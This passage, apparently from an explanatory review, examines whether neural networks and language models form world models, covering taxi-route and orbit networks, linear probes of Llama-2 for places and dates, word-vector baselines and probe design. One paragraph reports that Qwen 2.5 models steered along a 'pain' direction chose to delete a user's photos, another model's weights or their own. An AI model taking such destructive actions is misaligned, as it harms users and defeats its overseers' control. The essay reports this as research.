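Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The crude program scores 0 for compression on the first two histories in the table and 0 for recall on the first and third. The paper's example is Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, where a column is closed only when it is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, but its recall is 0.

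### Scores, a map and detours

| Training rides | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | Almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | Almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random rides almost never confused different places, but half the time it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. Compression, which measures this second kind of error, is strict because a pair of routes fails if a single continuation falls just under the threshold after one of them. This strictness can't fully explain the poor results of the other two networks, which also did badly at distinguishing different places.

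Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-ride network. Their software added a false street only when no real street could account for a move. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could have caused this, they randomly changed moves in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan.

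They then forced detours, replacing some of the network's moves with other legal ones and checking whether the rest of the ride stayed legal.

| Share of moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-route network, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random-ride network, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random-ride network, its least likely legal move | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

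The shortest-route network's training data contained no rides that recovered from a wrong turn. A driver with a map could recover without having seen an example, so the network's failure to do so is good evidence that it was not using a map to find its excellent routes.

### The map inside the random-ride network

These tests use only a network's outputs, so they can't distinguish a bad map from a good map that the network uses badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-ride network and found a good map. They averaged its activations at each intersection and used the resulting vectors to read the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, the reading was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

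The network also uses these vectors. In 200 trials, the researchers subtracted the vector for the taxi's real position and added the vector for another intersection, from which a different move led to the destination. The network chose that move in 93 per cent of trials. With vectors for random intersections, it did so in 8 per cent.

On their account, the network fails because it stops representing its position on the map correctly. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping directions, so a strong signal for one partly activates others. Training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, but half of the test rides began at least 32 moves away. When a ride has already taken many moves and is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger and make an illegal move likely. This could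 also explain the strange map, because Vafa and colleagues used random errors for comparison, and errors of this kind are not random.

In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, and the errors arose during the continuations. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on rides with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. These gains support their explanation that the network loses track of its position, but many failures remained, so it may have other problems too.

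Their defence applies only to networks trained on random rides. In the two trained on shortest routes, only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections met the same standard. One of these two found the best routes of all the networks, even though its map was among the least accurate.

Some of the random-ride network's poor performance came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the same rides for six passes through the data instead of one. Its compression score was 0.65, and 85 per cent of its rides stayed legal when three-quarters of the moves were replaced at random. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, these figures rose to 0.71 and 95 per cent.

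### From orbits to forces

Astronomy has a famous example of good prediction from a bad model. Teoh and colleagues note that Ptolemy's Earth-centred system accurately predicted movements in the sky but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. In the seventeenth century Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. Newton's law can also be used to answer questions unrelated to predicting orbits.

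Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). They then tested what the network carried over to new tasks about the same planets.

They call their method an inductive-bias probe, after the term for the kinds of pattern that a learner tends to assume when it has little data. It does not read activations. Suppose a network has learned to make legal moves on a street with five corners. The researchers give each corner a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the network a little further on 100 labelled histories, and see how it labels new ones. They repeat this with 100 random sets of labels. A network that relies on the corner should give two histories the same label if they end at the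 same corner, and should often give them different labels if they don't:

R-IB = P(same label | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same label | different states)

The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. On the five-corner street, a transformer (the type of network used in language models) always made legal moves but scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that carries everything forward in a running state, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks were more likely to confuse corners that had the same legal next moves, such as the three in the middle. Networks trained on Othello games showed the same tendency.

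For the orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When a simple predictor received the true masses and distances, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

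The five strange formulas all came from one network. They show that its predictions follow no simple law of mass and distance, not that it contains five laws of gravity, because a program that searches for formulas will return something even when no simple formula fits. The comparison also favored the simple predictor, because a planet's own mass can hardly be inferred from its path in these simulations. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements reveal more about both masses. The resulting formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ), so the difficulty of inferring mass is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

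### Whether a partial model is still a model

Kepler's ellipses were certainly a model of the solar system, although he had no law of force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that a network's design can determine whether it learns a model like Kepler's or one based on forces, like Newton's. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than those for distant ones. Even after training, position could be read linearly from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

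Liu and colleagues trained networks on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added. When a network was given the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions made better predictions, so the more accurate network was the one that better represented Kepler's ellipse, rather than Newton's force. But the simulated sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. This made the problem easier than the original one. The results also don't show that the 2025 network had learned ellipses.

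*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a more general case for imperfect models. It replies to the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of language models to blurry copies of the web by arguing that compression is a way of forming representations, not an alternative to having them. That argument is reasonable, but even a partial model should be consistent. Someone with an outdated map will make the same mistake at a missing bridge whichever way they approach it. The compression score measures this kind of consistency, so a low score is harder to excuse as approximation than a few wrong streets would be.

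People's mental maps are not fully consistent either. Somebody can walk home from the station every day and still draw a map on which the streets don't join up. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) similarly describes the human view of the world as a compressed abstraction, which language models learn from our texts. If people would also score below 1, such a score can't rule out a world model. But the taxi and orbit studies compared networks with perfect knowledge rather than with people, so we don't know how low a person would score. People can usually find another way when a road is closed, which the shortest-route network could not do.

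### Tests on large language models

Results from a network trained only on compass directions may not apply to one trained on much of the web, so the 2024 study also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" imply the same full arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one solution, but it scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5. These models are now more than two years old, and newer systems that can prove famous conjectures would probably keep track of the seating correctly.

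In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they had to guess what they were predicting, and the test covered only five solar systems. The test shows that these models did not readily apply Newton's law to unlabelled numbers, although they could have stated the law.

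Larger models can also give consistent answers without storing a single map. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 models with up to about 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They mostly stored each relationship separately and combined them only when a question required it. After the researchers edited the stored information, one model answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth. No single family tree fits both answers. The model's answers are normally consistent because the separately stored relationships are consistent with each other.

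A language model may also build a representation and then fail to use it, which is close to what happened in the random-ride taxi network. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) starts from a finding by Lepori and colleagues that models can form an internal representation of a network of connections described in the prompt and still fail at tasks that depend on it. Adding a few worked examples made the models rely on that representation more, although the representation itself did not improve.

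Many other tests measure one step at a time. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of a text-based science game with 57 per cent accuracy, rising to 73 per cent after three examples. Even a much higher one-step score would not establish that a model keeps a coherent record of the game, as the crude program on the long street shows.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) instead examines whole models of a situation. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote the possible states and moves in a form a computer could run. Of the 135 models written for controlled games, 134 ran and were internally consistent, compared with 104 of 135 for everyday scenarios. These results are much stronger than those of the taxi networks, but a system that can write a consistent model when asked doesn't necessarily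 use one when it answers other questions.

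## Places and dates read from Llama-2's activations

The taxi networks learned one city from lists of directions, while general language models learn from text about the whole world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to try to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models made by Meta. Many later claims about what language models represent also rely on linear probes.

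### How a linear probe works

Researchers run a name such as "Los Angeles" through the model and save the activations at its last token in one chosen layer. In the smallest Llama-2 model these are 4,096 numbers, a₁ to a₄₀₉₆. A probe for latitude multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted latitude = w₀ + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

Training the probe means finding good weights, while the language model stays as it is. With thousands of weights, a probe could simply memorise its training places. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which minimises

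Σ (true latitude − predicted latitude)² + λ Σ w²

The second sum makes large weights costly. Researchers choose λ, which sets the cost, by checking which value works best on training places left out of the fit. Then they score the probe on a separate set of test places:

R² = 1 − Σ (true − predicted)² ÷ Σ (true − mean)²

Suppose four test places lie at latitudes 60, 40, 20 and 0, so their mean is 30. If a probe predicts 50, 45, 20 and 5, its squared errors add up to 150. Predicting 30 every time would give 2,000, so R² is 1 − 150/2,000, or 0.925. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than the mean scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. Because the formula squares the errors, putting one place on the wrong continent can lower the score as much as hundreds of small misses.

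### A map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They also collected the names of 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years, such as Cleopatra, and trained probes to predict the year each died.

The probes for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, reached an R² of 0.911 for coordinates and 0.835 for year of death on names left out of their training. The probes for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, reached 0.881 and 0.785. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More flexible probes, which could combine the activations in nonlinear ways, scored hardly any better. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt also made little difference, but placing random words before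 the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world. They concluded that their evidence supported the second possibility, and that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim that a set of coordinates is a complete world model.

They also raised an objection to their own result, which is that the activations might contain only a yes-or-no signal for each country. A probe could then give the signal for France a weight of 46, the latitude of central France, and the signal for Peru a weight of −10. It would draw a good map of the world, but the geography would be in the probe's weights and not in the model.

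To test this objection, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. The average error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The researchers called this weak evidence against the objection, since signals for larger or smaller regions could produce the same result.

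### The same names with fixed word vectors

None of these tests measured how well a system with no map would do. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made that comparison by replacing the activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. A name of several words gets the average of their vectors. Barenholtz then trained the same kind of probe on the same training names.

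Averaged vectors from three published collections reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, so they predicted about half of the variation without any network processing the name. The vectors that Llama-2-7B assigns to tokens before its first layer scored about the same on coordinates, so the rest of its accuracy comes from its layers.

The fixed vectors work because people write about different places in different words. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue", two American universities. Southern places are closer to "dengue". A probe can combine many such hints to estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

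A weakness of averaging is that different places can share a name, as the 31 Washington counties in the United States do. Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors. Each Wikipedia article has its own fixed vector, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it shares links with. The next table covers the test items that have an entity vector. Pythia-2.8B is an older and smaller language model.

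| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Averaged word vectors (fastText) | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

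For dates, the entity vectors are about as good as Llama-2-7B. For places, they match Pythia's R², but Pythia's median error in kilometres is half as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia must make some very large ones even though it usually gets closer.

The comparison also favours the entity vectors. For the vectors, somebody has already worked out which Washington County the name refers to, whereas Llama-2 is given only the name. The vectors and the list of places also both come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents the result as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the right place is known.

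### The right country, and the right place within it

Barenholtz also measured how much of the score could come from countries alone. A predictor that receives each place's true country and outputs the average coordinates of that country's training places reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than those of every Llama-2 probe, even though the predictor gives all places in a country the same coordinates. For historical figures, a predictor that receives the century reaches an R² that rounds to 1.00.

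A real map should also arrange places within countries. Barenholtz tested this by correlating predicted with true positions after subtracting each country's average. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. No representation usefully ordered historical figures within their centuries. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage is mostly in coarse sorting, into the right country or century.

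That is fair for the dates, but another of Barenholtz's analyses suggests that it understates the geographic information in the activations. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error mostly by getting the country right, and gains little from fitting the details within each country. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that identified the country and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Removing the part that the GloVe vectors could also predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain a fair amount of local geography that the first probe did not use and averaged word vectors do not explain. Barenholtz didn't repeat this analysis with the entity vectors, which might explain more of it.

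A harder test left out a whole continent during training. Every representation then predicted the missing coordinates worse than a constant guess. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, its median longitude error was 152 degrees, most of the way to the opposite side of the globe.

This failure is evidence against a single pair of worldwide coordinates that a linear probe can read anywhere, but weaker evidence against the model having a map at all. No other continent lies as far west as the Americas, so the probe had to extrapolate, and longitude jumps from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west in the Pacific. A model that represented places accurately on a globe could fail the same test, because longitude is not a linear function of position on a globe.

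### Emotion, pain and changes in behaviour

Barenholtz extended the comparison to claims about inner states. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They derived these directions from short stories that Claude itself wrote under instructions never to name the emotion or use a synonym. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 similar ones about 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors gave the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. A story about desperation that avoids the word "desperate" can still use words related to arrest, unemployment and divorce.

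Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction for pain in 25 models. Their pain sentences include "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and their controls for fear include "The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:". They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so guessing would score 0.5. On sentences not used for fitting, the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, while averages of word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88. The averages fell to 0.66 to 0.71 when the controls described intense pleasant experiences, so they evidently capture less of the difference between good and bad excitement.

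A fixed table of word vectors has no behaviour, so it can't serve as a null model for experiments that change behaviour. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations of Qwen 2.5 models, or fine-tuned the models, the models chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without either change. Random directions of the same size had far less effect. The researchers think the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it prompts the models to try to escape pain, so the label "pain" should be treated with caution. But word statistics in the test sentences cannot explain the change in choices.

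There is similar evidence for places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose activity varied with location or time, and fixing one of them at different values changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted for a famous song, film and book. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that relied on geography. Barenholtz's results do not weaken any of these findings.

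### A floor made of letters

Even word vectors may be more than a probe needs. A name ending in "-grad" or "-ville" already narrows down where the place is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against what such simple features can achieve. Let T be the property to predict, such as latitude, O the simple features and I the full input. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] ÷ Var(T)

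ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] ÷ Var(T)

Var(T | O) is how much latitude still varies among names with the same simple features, and E takes the average over all names. If the features determine latitude completely, nothing varies and the floor is 1. If they are irrelevant, the floor is 0. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

share = (R² of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

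For place names, Garg took O to be counts of every run of two to four characters and trained several kinds of predictor on them, using the original split into training and test names. The floor for world places was 0.61. The ceiling is harder to find, because only someone who knows a city can tell its location from its name, and training on other names doesn't supply that knowledge. Garg therefore set the ceiling to 1, the highest possible value, which can only understate the model's share. For the largest Llama-2 model, the share is (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or 77 per cent.

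| Names | Floor from letters | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |

For places across the world, then, the model's activations hold much more information about location than the spelling of the names does. That advantage does not clearly appear within New York City, where Gurnee and Tegmark probed for the positions of nearly 20,000 schools, bridges, churches and other sites. The scores were low, but the largest model did best, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. However, the letters of the names alone score 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval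 from 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model's score of 0.36 is within that interval, and the smallest model's 0.22 is below it.

Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may just be better at using these clues. The original test with whole boroughs left out fits this explanation, since the largest model's error rose to 0.43, close to the chance level of 0.5. These results don't show that Llama-2 has no map of New York. The activations at the last token need not preserve every letter, so a probe can score below the floor even if they contain some geography.

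The share also depends on which simple features a researcher chooses. Garg's letters predict coordinates slightly better than Barenholtz's averaged word vectors do, which is a reason to try more than one comparison. If the entity vectors set the floor instead, the figures in the earlier table would leave Llama-2-7B with about half of the headroom for places and a tenth for dates. Those shares answer another question, namely what the model adds to fixed associations with a place that somebody has already identified. (Garg also computed floors for probes of Othello boards, of truth and of users' personal attributes, and some of those claims survived better than others.)

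### Why the months form a circle

Barenholtz's comparison shows that word statistics contain a rough map, and a mathematical theory explains how such structure arises. The clearest case is the calendar. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive such circles from how often words occur near each other.

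Let Pᵢⱼ be how often words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ how often each occurs at all. Their association score is roughly

Mᵢⱼ = log (Pᵢⱼ ÷ PᵢPⱼ)

The score is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often. Common methods for making word embeddings in effect choose vectors so that multiplying two words' vectors together (the dot product) roughly gives this score. Suppose the score for two months depends only on the time between them, so January and March have the same score as June and August. The second column below gives invented scores of this kind.

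| Months apart | Invented score | Product of two vectors on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.24 |
| 5 | −2 | −2.15 |
| 6 | −3 | −2.49 |

For the last column, the twelve months lie in calendar order, 30 degrees apart, on a circle of radius 1.58. The dot product of two points on a circle is the radius squared times the cosine of the angle between them, so for months k apart it is 2.49 × cos(30°k). No other arrangement that gives each month only two numbers comes closer to the invented scores overall.

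The reason is a property of any table in which only the distance matters. Give month i the value cos(30°i), and let C(k) be the score for months k apart. Now multiply every month's value by its score with month i and add up the twelve results:

Σ C(k) cos(30°(i + k)) = cos(30°i) × Σ C(k) cos(30°k)

The left side expands into cosine and sine terms, and the sine terms cancel because a month has the same score with the month k places later as with the month k places earlier. The result is the original pattern times a multiplier, which is 14.9 for the invented scores. The pattern sin(30°i) has the same multiplier. Other patterns, such as waves that rise and fall three times a year, are also only rescaled, but their multipliers are 2 or less. An embedding with few dimensions keeps the patterns with the largest multipliers, which here are the cosine and sine that together trace out a circle.

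Real text comes close to this assumption. In English Wikipedia, the score for two months depends mainly on the time between them and falls roughly exponentially as that time increases. The months' word embeddings form the predicted circle if "May", which is also a verb, is excluded. The months form the same circle in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, where the rest of the sentence makes clear that "May" is a month.

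Historical years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. For the American states, scores that fall with distance produce waves that vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can add these waves to recover latitude and longitude. That would explain why a probe can recover a rough map from both Llama-2's activations and fixed vectors. Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings, but the shapes they predicted also match those observed in language models well.

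### Deleting the sentences that pair two months

To test whether the circle depends on months being mentioned together, Karkada and colleagues set every score between two months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then made new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors came close to the original scores.

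The information remained in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Neighbouring months share many such words, so their vectors are close together even if the months never appear in the same sentence. The researchers confirmed this with a much smaller table containing only the months and ten seasonal words, which was enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover it.

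Geography seems to be similarly spread across the vocabulary. When Barenholtz removed the directions associated with 68 country names from the GloVe vectors, R² fell by only about 0.09 for each coordinate. Removing the most obvious words therefore can't rule out word statistics, just as a ban on naming an emotion didn't.

### Word statistics and the world

A map that comes from word statistics can still be about the world, because the world shapes the statistics. People write "ski" near "December" because much of the northern hemisphere has snow then. In Karkada and colleagues' embeddings, the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. A map compiled from travellers' letters is still a map of the country they travelled through, and Piantadosi and Hill make a similar argument about inferring concepts from text. Gurnee and Tegmark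 therefore present a false choice between statistics and reality. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack models of the world.

The reply shows only that vectors carry information about the world, which is the most permissive of the three conceptions of representation, and it applies to a fixed table of word vectors as much as to Llama-2. It also doesn't establish reference. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work by Louwerse and Benesh showing that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Middle-earth does not exist, so recovering a good map from text cannot by itself show that the names in the text refer to real places.

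The shape also doesn't show how a model uses it. GPT-2 has the circles for days and months but fails at questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from Meta, also places the months on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that, to work out which month comes six months after August, it adds the numbers in base 10, as it would for ordinary sums, instead of moving halfway round the circle. It converts the result back to the circle only in its late layers.

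Places and dates are also an easy case for fixed vectors because they stay the same. Los Angeles is in the same place in every sentence, so one vector per name can encode its location. Maria's keys move, and averaged word vectors can't track their location because, like word counts, these vectors ignore word order. Barenholtz recommends tests in which the text puts something in a place that neither its name nor the surrounding words would suggest.

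Some experiments have tested models on described scenes. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted activations along directions that stood for the positions of objects. The answers changed as intended in all 100 cases each for "above" and "below", but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed models' answers, by replacing activations in the middle layers. But its probes for positions reached an R² of at most 0.40, and the features that mattered for one kind of spatial task overlapped little with those for another.

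## Robot programs with their meanings swapped

A probe might seem to show that a model tracks the location of Maria's keys even if the model doesn't. Suppose researchers train a probe on activations from thousands of stories like hers, labeling each story with the correct location. Even if the activations only record the words in order, the probe could learn from the labels that the keys are in whatever place follows the word "to". It would then score well even though the model had not worked out where the keys were.

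### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. If "dog" got the label for prepositions, it kept that label in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

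| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a probe combine activations in more complicated ways before it predicts. Adding one with 1,000 units raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on real parts of speech and by more than 21 points on randomly assigned ones, so the layer mostly helped the probe memorise.

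However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model.

Researchers also can't use random labels to detect a probe that might solve Maria's story itself. A probe that had learned to follow the keys from a record of the words would do well with the real labels and badly with random ones, because random labels follow no rule it could learn. Its selectivity would be high, and researchers might wrongly credit the model with following the keys.

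### The limit on information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. Let S be a text, R the activations it produces and T the property to read, such as the location of the keys. The information that R carries about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows R. The model computes R from S, so R cannot contain anything about T that was not already in S:

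I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If the bag and the drawer are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty, and the story removes all of it. The activations remove all of it too, as long as no two texts produce exactly the same activations, because someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the text. A model that has worked out where the keys are and a model that has only stored the words therefore both carry one bit. (Garg's ceiling on probe scores relies on the same limit.)

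Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, in terms of information, a probe that finds linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task. They recommend using the best probe available, and say a perfect one would reveal facts about language but nothing about the model. In their tests, BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than fixed fastText word vectors in only five of eleven languages. They suggest that probes can still measure how easy the information is to extract, but they leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

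### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes a test designed to distinguish a stored program from a worked-out result. The test uses Karel, a teaching language in which commands steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. Some squares contain obstacles or markers. The version used in the paper has five commands: move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker.

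The experiment used 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, each run on five random starting grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids, the five finishing grids and then the program. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict these texts token by token. The texts did not include the grids produced between the first command and the last.

By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of 10,000 new sets of grids. A program counted as correct only if it worked for all five pairs in the set. Jin and Rinard divide the training into three phases.

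| Phase | Part of training | Programs the model wrote | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | First half | Very repetitive | About 10% |
| Syntax acquisition | Third quarter | Much more varied | 10% to 25% |
| Semantics acquisition | Last quarter | About equally varied | 25% to over 90% |

The phase names are slightly stronger than the measurements justify. The researchers allowed the model to write only valid commands, so its programs were well formed from the start, and the change in the "syntax" phase was in their variety. During the last phase, more of the model's programs worked, and they became shorter on average than the ones used to make the grids, so the model was not just reproducing typical training programs.

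While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard saved its activations, averaged over the layers. They then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it was facing an obstacle. In the second half of training, the average accuracy across these three predictions rose and was strongly correlated with the share of correct programs (R² of 0.904 for the linear probe). This correlation is weak evidence of a connection, since many things improve together as a network trains. It also doesn't show whether the model or the probe was working out the robot's movements.

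### One program with three sets of meanings

Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant but kept the programs and the activations the same. They reran every program under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict where the robot would be.

| Command | Original meaning | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | Move | Move | Turn left |
| turnRight | Turn right | Turn left | Move |
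| turnLeft | Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| putMarker | Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |
| pickMarker | Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |

Suppose the robot starts facing north with no obstacles nearby, and the program is move, turnRight, move, putMarker.

| After the command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing north | At the start, facing west |
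| turnRight | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| move | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing south |
| putMarker | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing east |

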